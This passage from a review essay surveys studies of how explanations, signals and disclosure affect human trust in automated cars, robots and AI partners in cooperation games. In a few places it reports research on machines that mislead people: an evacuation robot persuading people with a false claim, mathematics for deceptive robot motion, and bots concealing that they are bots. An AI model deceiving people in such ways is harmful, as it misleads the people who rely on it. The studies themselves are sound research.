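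The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers compared six measures of safe driving, including collisions and speeding, and found a significant effect only on drifting, with a p-value of about 0.011. Testing each of the two messages and their combination on six measures makes 18 tests. If these were independent, at least one would give a result that strong by chance about 18% of the time. With only 16 students in each group, the experiment needs repeating.

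Koo and colleagues also report that drivers felt worst when they heard both messages, perhaps because they had too much to take in. But the paper describes higher scores as more positive and then gives the higher score to the group it says felt least positive, so it is uncertain whether the safest message was also unpleasant. Drivers rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable when they heard why it was braking. But the car always braked for a real hazard, so the experiment can't show whether a plausible reason would have led drivers to accept unnecessary braking.

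### Explaining a request to take over

When a car needs the driver to take over, explaining why could show the driver where to look. Körber and colleagues (2018) put 40 people through three takeovers in a simulator and gave half of them the reason after each request. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) report in *Look Who's Talking Now* that the explanations made drivers feel they understood the system and the takeovers better, but did not significantly increase their trust. These results concern attitudes. A driver who learns afterwards that the lane markings had disappeared might recognise the problem next time, but the explanation comes too late to help with that takeover.

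*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) measured whether drivers obeyed takeover requests. Thirty people drove with two voice agents, one that described the upcoming event and immediately gave its reasons, and another that gave its reasons only if the driver asked. The agents' statements were all accurate for some participants and only 67% accurate for the others.

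Drivers obeyed fewer takeover requests from the less accurate agent when reasons came only on request, but accuracy made no clear difference when reasons came automatically. Perhaps the automatic reasons made the less accurate agent more persuasive, or perhaps drivers who had to ask for reasons thought harder about the answers. Taylor and colleagues found no change in drivers' reported trust.

The researchers treat obeying a request as a sign of trust, but obeying isn't necessarily appropriate. If an agent wrongly describes a roadblock as an accident but is right that the driver needs to take over, ignoring its request would be underreliance.

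Stated trust also diverged from behaviour in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021). Forty-two people watched 30 videos of takeover situations with a system that was 95%, 80% or 70% accurate. Their reported trust quickly adjusted to the system's accuracy, but their behaviour also depended on whether they had started with too much or too little trust.

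### How much time does a driver need?

A sentence such as "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes two or three seconds to speak, which is a large part of the time available in an emergency. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied how time affects drivers' responses to a car's suggestions. They first asked 315 people how good or bad various outcomes would be, such as saving time or avoiding a crash. They then calculated the value of each response as

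p × (value if the suggestion is right) + (1 − p) × (value if it is wrong),

where p is the car's accuracy. Suppose a car that is right 80% of the time suggests swerving. If swerving is worth 10 when the suggestion is right and −20 when it is wrong, then following the suggestion is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If ignoring it is worth −15 when it is right and 5 when it is wrong, then ignoring it is worth −11, so the driver should swerve.

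In two simulator experiments with 54 people each, drivers' choices were close to the best by this standard when they had more than 3.5 seconds to decide. With less time, they tended to choose the cautious action whatever the car suggested. An explanation that takes up those seconds could therefore leave a driver worse off than a short alarm.

However, the calculation uses the car's average accuracy, so the ideal driver in the example swerves whenever the car suggests it, even though the car is wrong one time in five. The results therefore don't show that extra time helps drivers spot errors.

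### Drivers who stop watching

Explanations can help with a takeover only if the driver is paying attention. In March 2018, a Tesla in Mountain View, California, steered into a highway barrier while Autopilot, its partial automation system, was on, and the driver died. The driver had told family that the car had steered towards the same barrier on previous trips, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver did not respond, probably because of a phone game and overreliance on Autopilot.

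The driver therefore knew about this weakness, which is the kind of knowledge explanations are supposed to provide, but still crashed. One crash can't show how often this happens, but it supports Bainbridge's point that the hard part of supervising a reliable machine is continuing to watch it. It also suggests that warning drivers to look back at the road may matter more than explaining the car's reasoning better.

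*Do you trust me?* suggests that drivers can become comfortable with automation quickly. Participants spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself, while an experimenter in the back seat secretly controlled part of it. When the car later swerved to avoid a sudden hazard, most participants did not intervene. The researchers take this as a sign of trust, but they didn't ask about trust, and some drivers may have been too surprised to react. Not intervening was also the right response if the car was avoiding the hazard safely.

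A failure doesn't necessarily make drivers more careful for long. In *How Can I Trust You?*, people using conditional automation in a simulator trusted it less immediately after it failed, but their trust later recovered fully. They watched the road more and took over more often when the driving was riskier, even without an explanation. *Under pressure* compared silent failures in a simulated automated car with explicit ones and found no significant difference in trust ratings. Drivers who left the car in control after a failure gave it higher trust ratings than those who took over, but the ratings can't show whether trust caused them to leave it in control.

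### Explanations for passengers

Du and colleagues studied whether an automated car should explain its actions before or after taking them. Thirty-two people sat in a simulator while the car did all the driving. In one drive it gave no explanations. In another it explained each unexpected action seven seconds beforehand, as in "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." In a third it explained within a second after acting, and in a fourth it explained and then asked for permission.

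People trusted and liked the car more when it explained its actions beforehand than when it gave no explanation. Explaining afterwards didn't have this benefit, and none of the conditions clearly changed anxiety or mental workload. Asking for permission didn't improve trust ratings either, and it made the car seem less intelligent than explaining beforehand did.

The benefit may have come from the advance warning rather than the reason given. Du's team didn't test a version that said only "Slowing down" seven seconds ahead, which would also have prepared people for the braking. The events differed between drives too, which may have affected trust. For example, people may have trusted a car less when it changed lanes for a truck that had stopped abruptly than when it slowed for an oversized vehicle. All the results come from questionnaires, and the car always acted sensibly, so the study doesn't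 show whether passengers would notice if the car drove dangerously.

### When the explanation is wrong but the driving is right

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when a car drives well but explains its driving badly. In an online study, 232 people watched 10- to 30-second videos of simulated drives. Each person saw nine situations, each in three versions with identical driving but different explanations. For example, a car braking for a pedestrian might explain this correctly, say it was braking for a cyclist, or say it was merging right because of a cyclist.

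| Explanation | Confidence in the car's driving (out of 10) | Comfort relying on the car (out of 10) | Would rather rely on the car than take control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.16 | 4.59 | 37% |
| Wrong reason | 3.68 | 3.48 | 24% |
| Wrong action and reason | 2.84 | 2.71 | 16% |

Confidence in the driving fell further when the action the car wrongly announced would have caused a crash. The researchers were surprised that explanation errors affected ratings of the driving at all, since participants could see that the car drove well every time.

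Lowering those ratings can be a sound inference. A short clip of good driving is weak evidence that a car is safe, because even a dangerous car drives well most of the time. An explanation that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may reveal a fault in how the car recognises objects. Suppose one car in five has such a fault, and that a faulty car gives a wrong explanation in 30% of situations while a sound car does so in 5%. After one wrong explanation, the chance that the car is faulty rises from 20% to

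(0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 60%.

The inference fails if the explanation comes from a separate system. Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, points out that the talking assistants in cars are usually separate from the software that drives. Some can only observe the car's behaviour from outside, as a passenger would, even though they seem to speak for the car. Hardin gives the example of LINGO-1, from the self-driving company Wayve. If such an assistant is wrong in 20% of situations whether or not the car is faulty, a wrong explanation leaves the chance of a fault unchanged at 20%.

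By the same reasoning, fluent and correct explanations from a separate assistant are no evidence that the car drives well. This matters more as carmakers add conversational assistants, because *When2Talk* (2026) cites evidence that speech can make people trust a car more and see it as more human. Hardin warns that an assistant may seem to understand or control the driving when it does neither, and notes that nobody has studied how people react on learning that the two are separate. Telling people about the separation may not be enough, since an earlier experiment described by Hardin found that using different voices for the driving system and entertainment made no significant difference to trust.

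The design of Kaufman's experiment may also have affected the size of the effect. Participants saw the same drive three times with different explanations, which drew attention to the errors and may have suggested that their ratings should change. The choice to take control was hypothetical, so the study didn't test behaviour. Participants' general trust in automated vehicles was about the same before and after the study, so a few wrong explanations seem to have lowered their opinion of the car in the clip but not of automated cars in general.

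### Signals for people outside

A driver can wave a pedestrian across the road, but an automated car may have nobody in the driver's seat. Designers have proposed putting lights, symbols or text on the outside of the car to show whether it will stop.

Pedestrians don't necessarily use the information a vehicle displays. Clamann and colleagues (2017) tested displays on a vehicle that pedestrians believed was automated. They found that most people still decided when to cross by judging the vehicle's movement. Many nevertheless said that automated vehicles would need displays, so their stated preferences were a poor guide to what they used.

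Once people learn that a display is reliable, however, they may follow it into danger. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had 60 people repeatedly cross a virtual street. A light on the car normally came on only when the car was going to stop, and people stepped out earlier when it came on before the car began to brake. In two trials, the light came on but the car kept going, and many people walked into the road the first time. This is overreliance in the strict sense, and it shows that a signal can save pedestrians time when it is right but also lead them to stop checking the car's speed.

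A car that displays "Walk" can also mislead a pedestrian even if it stops, because a car in the next lane may not. "Stopping" is a safer message because it describes only what that car is doing and leaves the pedestrian to check the other lane. Braking early and visibly conveys the same information without a display, and it is harder to get wrong because the car is already slowing down.

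## Do explanations and readable movement help people work with robots?

A robot's movements can reveal its intentions, much as early braking does for a car. Someone who shares a table with a robot arm may only need to know which object it is reaching for, early enough to reach for a different one.

### Movement that reveals a goal

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two kinds of readable movement. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early and confidently. Their model assumes that people expect efficient movement, so every path has a cost, such as its length. The most predictable path maximises

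P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−cost of path),

which makes it the cheapest path. A legible path maximises the probability that an observer who has seen only part of the movement gives to the true goal:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour).

Here P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed before the movement began. The detour is the cost so far plus the lowest possible cost of finishing, minus the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from the start. The legibility score averages the probability from the formula over the whole movement, giving early moments more weight.

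Suppose two cups stand 40 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and one 10 centimetres to the right. The hand is reaching for the cup on the right, the observer at first thinks both cups are equally likely targets, and each centimetre of travel carries a penalty of half a unit. When the hand has moved 10 centimetres forward, it will be 2.5 centimetres right of centre on a straight path, or 8 centimetres on a path that bows outwards.

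| | Straight path | Bowed path |
|---|---|---|
| Detour if the goal is the right cup | 0 cm | 1.6 cm |
| Detour if the goal is the left cup | 1.6 cm | 6.6 cm |
| Probability of the right cup | 69% | 92% |

The bowed path reveals the goal sooner, but someone who already knew the goal would consider that path less than half as likely as the straight one. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict in this way.

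In the model, the two cups are the only possible goals, so swinging the hand even further to the right always makes the observer more certain. A real observer may wonder whether the robot is reaching for something else or has broken. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far a path could depart from the expected one. Exaggeration within the limit helped novices identify the goal, but going beyond it confused them and made them less confident about what the robot was doing.

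Readable movement also seems to help when people and robots work together physically. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that it improved performance in a shared task, made the collaboration more fluent, and raised ratings of qualities such as trust and comfort. It could also help people catch mistakes, since someone who sees early that the robot's hand is heading for the wrong cup has time to stop it. But unlike model reconciliation, it doesn't correct the person's understanding of the task, so it can't show why the robot chose that cup. Dragan also extends the mathematics to deceptive movement, so how much a path reveals depends on what its designers want.

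### Errors that people can anticipate

People can also learn to anticipate a machine's errors without any explanation. In the missile-defence game described earlier, Daronnat and colleagues compared equally accurate agents whose aiming errors were either always in the same direction, such as above and to the right, or in random directions. Players could take over the aiming at any time.

With the more reliable agents, players stopped 82% of missiles when the agent's errors were consistent and 72% when they were random, compared with 64% for players working alone. Players spent about 5 seconds of each 90-second round correcting the agent with consistent errors and 11 seconds correcting the one with random errors. They also reported more trust and less workload with the consistent agent. Their results suggest that they were right to rely more on it.

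Consistency made little difference with the less reliable agents. Players stopped 60% of missiles with the consistent one and 58% with the random one, slightly fewer than they stopped alone, and trusted both equally little. The game had no condition with explanations, so it didn't test whether telling players about the random agent's errors would have helped. That seems unlikely, since a player warned that the next shot may miss in any direction still wouldn't know where to aim.

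### When a robot explains itself

Some robot errors have causes, such as a faulty sensor, that a person can't see in the robot's behaviour. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), participants searched buildings in a simulated town with a scout robot, which went ahead to judge whether each building was safe. They then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time but prevented fatal injuries. One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe.

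Some participants received only the robot's judgement. Others also received either its confidence, such as 78%, or what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected. These are the results for the faulty robot:

| Robot's message | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed | Trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement only | about 78% | about 57% | 71.9% | 52.2% | 4.31 |
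| With sensor readings | about 91% | about 34% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 6.07 |
| With confidence | about 96% | about 28% | 91.9% | 97.1% | 6.15 |

The rates for following right and wrong advice are estimates based on the reported shares of correct decisions and of decisions that matched the robot's advice, and on an assumed robot error rate of 16.7%, the figure Wang and colleagues give. They suggest that explanations helped people use good advice and reject bad advice, which explanations did in few of the experiments on clinicians or vehicle operators. Overall compliance did not change significantly.

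The robot's other sensors probably explain this success. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might still pick up hostile conversation, and this disagreement lowered the robot's confidence. Participants could therefore learn to put on the gear when confidence was low or the sensor readings conflicted. A fault that affected all the sensors in the same way would give no such warning.

Participants who received explanations gave the faulty robot about the same trust ratings as others gave the perfect one, so their trust was poorly calibrated even though their decisions were good. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations made the faulty robot more useful and therefore more deserving of trust. People who saw only a confidence figure also felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, although they couldn't have learned from it that the camera was broken. For the perfect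 robot, explanations made no significant difference.

### Explanations that people like

An explanation can also raise trust without describing the part of the system that matters most for the task. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a robot that learned to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps, from people wearing a glove with force sensors. One component planned the sequence of actions, such as push, twist and pull. The other chose the next action from the forces on the gripper. The robot did best with both components. On the bottle with the most difficult cap, the force component alone did better than the planner alone.

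Edmonds and colleagues showed 150 people videos of the robot opening a bottle once and failing once. Different groups saw the planned actions as they unfolded, the forces on the gripper, both, a written summary at the end, or no explanation. People who saw the planned actions, with or without the forces, trusted the robot more than those who saw no explanation. Seeing only the forces had no significant effect on trust. They conclude that the components that best foster trust aren't necessarily those that contribute most to performance.

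That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference in trust between people who saw only the actions and those who saw only the forces was not significant. None of the differences in trust would remain significant after a standard correction for comparing all ten pairs of groups.

The experiment provides better evidence about understanding. Participants later watched new videos without explanations and predicted the robot's next action. People who had seen the planned actions, alone or with the forces, predicted better than those who had seen no explanation, and both differences would remain significant after the correction. The written summary also seemed to improve predictions, though less clearly, and it did not raise trust. The researchers treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, but someone who correctly predicts that a robot will fail may not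 trust it.

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested whether understanding an agent better improves teamwork. In their first experiment, 48 people watched a person and a software agent build a house in the video game Minecraft. Short status messages helped the viewers understand the agent's decisions. A decision tree showing every rule the agent was using also helped them predict what it would do next.

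In the second experiment, 30 people built the house themselves while the agent gathered materials. The 13 slower players, whom the researchers call novices, finished sooner with status messages than with no explanation or with the decision tree. The 17 faster players, or experts, took longer when they had explanations. This may be because experts could already guess what a cooperative partner would do, so reading about it only took time away from building. Players overall still rated the agent with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent that gave no explanation.

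The split between novices and experts needs confirmation, because the researchers divided the players after noticing two clusters in how quickly they built alone. Everyone had at least 20 hours' experience of the game, so the "novices" were not beginners. But the experiment shows that understanding a partner better doesn't always help the team, especially when the person has to read and act at the same time.

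### Following a robot that has failed

People may rely on a robot even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided participants to a meeting room, but for some it first went into the wrong room and circled. Smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door participants had entered through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had seen its earlier mistake.

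Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that some volunteers followed a robot even after an experimenter told them it had broken down. In another test, some people still obeyed the robot when it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of an emergency.

Following the robot to the back exit was not clearly a mistake. A visitor might reasonably assume that an emergency robot knows where the fire is, even if it is bad at finding meeting rooms. Participants may also have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. But neither assumption justifies walking towards a blocked room.

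Explaining the robot's earlier failure might not have corrected this reliance, since telling people it had broken down did not. Explaining its current directions would give people more to check. If the robot said that smoke was blocking the front door, someone who could see a clear path to that door would have grounds to ignore it. The researchers did not test this, and a later experiment shows that explanations can also increase reliance.

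Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, ran a simulated evacuation online. The robot first took people on a needlessly long route, then pointed to one exit while a crowd ran towards another. In an earlier experiment without messages, 12% of people followed the robot. In this one, 22% followed when it only asked them to, 25% when it added "because I am a robot", 32% when it called itself an emergency robot, and 44% when it claimed to know the closest exit.

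Adding "because I am a robot" to the plain request increased compliance by only three percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although Nayyar and colleagues warn that even an empty explanation may influence people. The content of the message seems to have mattered more. The most persuasive content was misleading, because both exits were equally far away. People could not check the claim, so the message made them more willing to follow the robot without helping them judge whether they should.

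### Explaining a failure afterwards

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a physical robot arm that was made to fail. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper too loosely and carried on as if it were holding the piece. It then ignored the failure, apologised and said something might have gone wrong, or apologised and explained the cause. When it explained a misplaced piece or a failed grip, it also corrected the mistake.

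When the robot misplaced or missed a piece, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the failure than if it ignored it. The full explanation, which came with a correction, was not significantly better than the vague apology. After the robot froze, neither message clearly affected trust, perhaps because everyone had seen it stop and start again. Admitting an error therefore seems to matter more for trust than explaining its cause, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the admission from that of the apology.

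Tabatabaei and colleagues also compared repeated failures of one kind with failures of different kinds. People rated the robot as more intelligent after a second failure if it was the same kind as the first, but their trust did not differ significantly. These results only weakly support the finding that people cope better with consistent errors.

An apology may improve how people feel about a robot more than what they believe it can do. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), apologies and expressive sounds after a failure made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability. This partial recovery is the right outcome for reliance unless the cause of the failure is gone, because apologising does not make a robot with a loose gripper more likely to hold the next piece.

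A robot's refusal can look like a failure if people can't see the reason for it. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people fight fires in a computer game with a robot teammate that at one point refused to help for 30 seconds. It told half of them "I'm busy" and gave the others the real reason, that it first had to help someone leave the building. Trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5 in both groups. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 7.9 among people who had heard the reason, but only to 6.2 among the rest.

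The evidence for this benefit is mixed. Scores on a longer trust questionnaire fell about as much with the reason (5.8 points) as without it (6.4 points). "I'm busy" is also curt, so some of the difference may be due to tone. Still, the player could not have learned from the movements of a robot in another room that it was rescuing someone.

### When movement is enough

Good behaviour can restore reliance without an explanation. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss. Failures to grip the bottle and long freezes reduced their confidence in the robot most. But if the robot then completed the task, people bet on it about as confidently as if it had never failed,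 and further successes restored confidence after every kind of failure.

Experience with a robot can also make an earlier explanation unnecessary. Rosenthal and Carter (2020) found in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* that an explanation affected people's trust at first, but the effect faded as they watched the robot repeatedly. People who had received no explanation ended up trusting it just as much as those who had.

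Movement is therefore likely to work better than words when the person can see the robot, needs to know only what it will do next, and has little time to read or listen. For example, a robot can bring a cup to where a person's hand is waiting, while a spoken sentence about the handover would come too late to help. None of these experiments directly compared legible movement with a spoken message about the same goal, so how much better movement works is unknown.

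Smooth movement can also hide a mistake. In one video, the robot picked up a reusable thermos instead of the plastic bottle and dropped it neatly in the trash. Violette and colleagues found that 42% of viewers counted this as a success, and confidence in the robot hardly changed. With a legible reach, the thermos's owner could have seen early which object the robot was going for, but only if they were watching. Someone looking elsewhere would need the robot to name the object before picking it up.

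## Does transparency make people cooperate with a machine that has goals of its own?

A robot that hands someone a cup shares that person's goal, but an automated car that meets another driver on a narrow road may have a goal that conflicts with the driver's, because its passengers also want to get through first.

### The prisoner's dilemma

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with two cars approaching each other on a road narrowed by a broken-down truck. If both slow down, they can pass safely. If only one slows, the other gets through without losing time. If neither slows, both have to brake hard and stop. The table uses the points from the paper's experiments, with the blue driver's first.

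| | Red car slows | Red car pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| Blue car slows | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| Blue car pushes on | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

A driver always earns 30 points more by pushing on than by slowing, so two selfish drivers end up with 30 points each, when each could have had 70 if both had slowed.

Expectations matter more if the drivers keep meeting. Suppose that after each meeting there is an 80% chance of another, so they meet five times on average. If the red driver slows until the blue driver pushes on, and then always pushes on, the blue driver expects 5 × 70 = 350 points from always slowing and 100 + 4 × 30 = 220 from always pushing on. If the red driver always pushes on, the blue driver expects 120 points from slowing once and then pushing on, and 150 from always pushing on. If the red driver must be one of these two types, slowing at first is worthwhile when the chance of meeting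 the more cooperative type is above about 19%.

If the red car is automated, its designers could tell the blue driver that it is a machine (with a "driverless" sign), what it intends to do ("I will slow if you do"), or why it did something ("I pushed on because you did last time"). Most experiments have tested the first kind of disclosure, which gives the driver the least information about what the car will do next.

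### Telling people that their partner is a machine

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma online. Of these, 350 had a human partner and 348 had a bot that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged defection (not cooperating). The researchers told 170 of the people with a human partner the truth and told the other 180 that their partner was a bot. They told 188 of the people with a bot the truth and told the other 160 that it was human.

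Overall, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. Cooperation between humans declined as the game went on, while bots kept their partners' cooperation steady. But revealing that a partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage. People also cooperated less with humans they believed to be bots, so the bots' behaviour can't fully explain the drop.

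Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues attribute the drop to a prejudice that people had before the game began. However, the label made no clear difference in the first round, when players had not yet seen their partner move. In the second round it did have an effect, about half as large as that of whether the partner had just cooperated. The first-round estimate is too imprecise to rule out a prejudice, but people may instead have interpreted the same moves differently when they thought a bot had made them.

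The researchers also told 190 other players that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat it as human. This had essentially no effect. The advice didn't include what the bot would do if players cooperated, which they needed to know to judge whether cooperating was worthwhile.

These results suggest a trade-off between honesty about a bot's identity and the players' joint payoff. Hiding that a player is a bot could even benefit people, since those who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more. But a bot can't ask someone for permission to hide that it is a bot without giving itself away, so Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that society would have to agree on a general policy. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted on the study in Nature Middle East (2019), would prefer people to have a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction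 could cause material or psychological harm.

Later experiments with language models also found that disclosure reduced cooperation. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), people cooperated 49% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when an AI system made the other player's decision and 57% when a human did. When they didn't know which it was, they behaved much as they did with humans. The average payoff in that game was only 3.2% lower with the AI.

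In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played 50 rounds with each of three partners, all of which were really GPT-4 Turbo. Players cooperated 54% of the time when they thought the partner was human, and just under 48% when they thought it was a language model or a rule-based program. The researchers told players that the rule-based program was interpretable and predictable, but didn't show them its rules. Most players considered it more reliable than the language model, but they cooperated with it no more often. The sample was small, and the gap between human and machine partners came mainly from the men.

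Disclosure may matter less in groups. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that cooperation in groups of people and AI agents depends on how members behave, not on which of them are machines.

### Telling people what the machine will do

Nobody in Jiang's or Ishowo-Oloko's experiments could talk to their partner. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) let a version of Ishowo-Oloko's bot exchange messages. Their algorithm, S#, works out a set of strategies for the game, each with its own messages. It narrows these to ones that could earn an acceptable payoff and that fit the partner's latest proposal, then picks one. It announces its plan in set phrases, such as "Let's cooperate", and follows it for several rounds before choosing again. Because the messages come from the strategy it is about to use, it usually does what it has announced.

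In the final study, 66 people played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether people played each other or the algorithm S#. This is good evidence that stating intentions helps. But the computer interface hid whether the partner was a person or a machine, so the study doesn't show that messages would work as well when people know they come from a machine.

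Announcing a plan seems to help by itself. In a game about sharing blocks, an earlier version of S# that ignored people's replies still earned substantially more when it sent messages than when it didn't. S# also responded to what people proposed, and some of the benefit may have come from that.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2, which the instructions described as an AI chatbot. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% when they chatted with the AI once before each game, and 85% when they chatted before every round. Cooperation was about 8 percentage points lower with a human partner they could chat with before every round, but this difference was of borderline significance and had faded by the last three games.

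The AI started with cooperation in nearly every game, with or without chat. Without chat, only 50% to 65% of participants did the same, and when cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first. Mutual cooperation rose with experience, from 34% of rounds in the first three games to 52% in the last three. With a single chat before each game, it was already 79% in the first three.

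The chat may have worked by revealing the AI's plan, since GPT-5.2 often stated a rule such as copying the participant's last move. But participants also made promises, and may have cooperated because they felt bound by them. An experiment in which the AI states its plan and people can't reply would separate these explanations. The study also had no human pairs without chat, so the results can't show whether chat removed an existing reluctance to cooperate with machines. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports that agents built on language models can overcome that reluctance.

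Conversation may also make people too trusting. When participants could chat before every round, an estimated 40% followed a strategy of always cooperating with the AI, compared with 15% with a human partner. This difference is uncertain (p = 0.062), and there were so few defections that unconditional cooperators were hard to tell from people who would have retaliated. GPT-5.2 rarely took advantage of anyone, so the experiment can't show whether people would protect themselves from an agent that broke a promise to cooperate. Studies in which an AI's advice is always right have a similar limitation.

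### Exploiting a cooperative machine

People may decline to cooperate with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and see a chance to profit. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) separated these motives in nine experiments by recording what players expected. Each person played a game once, knowing whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as human players had.

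| Game | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The trust game provides the strongest evidence. The second player knows that the first has cooperated, and chooses between 70 points for each player and 100 for themselves with nothing for their partner. Fear of defection therefore can't explain why so few people returned an AI's cooperation. In the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner earns less, and people cooperated with the AI almost as often as with humans. The prisoner's dilemma result is weaker because it is significant only in a one-sided test.

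In another game, players who exploited a partner's kindness felt much less guilty if the partner was an AI. They may not have done anything wrong, since a machine has no use for money and the loss of joint payoff matters only if someone would have received the machine's share. But in repeat experiments, some participants learned that the AI was earning money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the trust game.

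*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* gives more weight to expectations. Its participants rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 versus 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4), and the paper attributes their lower cooperation with AI to this difference. If that is right, people should cooperate more when they can see that a machine intends to cooperate. But if Karpus and colleagues are right, seeing this could show them that they can safely exploit the machine.

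A conditional promise such as "I will cooperate as long as you do" could reassure a nervous player and give a selfish one a reason to cooperate, because exploiting the machine once means losing its cooperation later. That deterrent works only if the players meet repeatedly. Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Niszczota and colleagues in which communication also increased cooperation with language models in games played only once, so the deterrent can't fully explain why talking helps.

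People also exploit machines more readily in some countries than in others. Karpus and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma and compared them with the earlier American players. In the trust game, 56% of second players in Japan returned an AI's cooperation and 66% returned a human's, compared with 34% and 75% in the United States. Players in Japan who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7.

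The data show only that this kind of exploitation is weaker in Japan, though the researchers conclude that it is absent there. Across the two games, among Japanese players who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. That difference may be real or due to chance.

### A car that always gives way

On a real road, a collision is usually worse than giving way, so the game of chicken fits many situations better than the prisoner's dilemma. In Karpus's version, both players get 70 points if both yield and nothing if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. If the other car yields with probability q, a driver can expect

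70q + 20(1 − q) from yielding, and 100q from pushing on.

Pushing on is better when q, the chance that the other car gives way, is above 40%. A driver who is unsure about the other car may yield, but one who knows that it always gives way can push on safely. Labelling a car as automated could be enough to tell drivers that it will give way, if they know how such cars behave. A display that announces each stop would make this clearer.

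A pedestrian who steps in front of an automated car that can be trusted to stop is relying on it appropriately, but this may slow the passengers' journey. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, who was senior author on the 2021 study, warns that automated cars will cause jams on side roads if nobody lets them join the traffic. A car can't make drivers give way by threatening to crash, and it may never meet the same driver again, so it may have no chance to retaliate later.

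The warning is plausible, but it extrapolates from anonymous games with at most a couple of dollars at stake. The evidence is weaker for chicken than for the trust game. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the chicken experiment with different descriptions of the AI, more people cooperated with it. They attribute this partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. On a road, drivers may also see the people they are delaying. In *Philosophy*, an LMU Munich news item on the 2025 study, Karpus conjectures that driverless taxis may catch on in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York. The games can't show how drivers in these cities would behave.

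### Telling people why the machine defected

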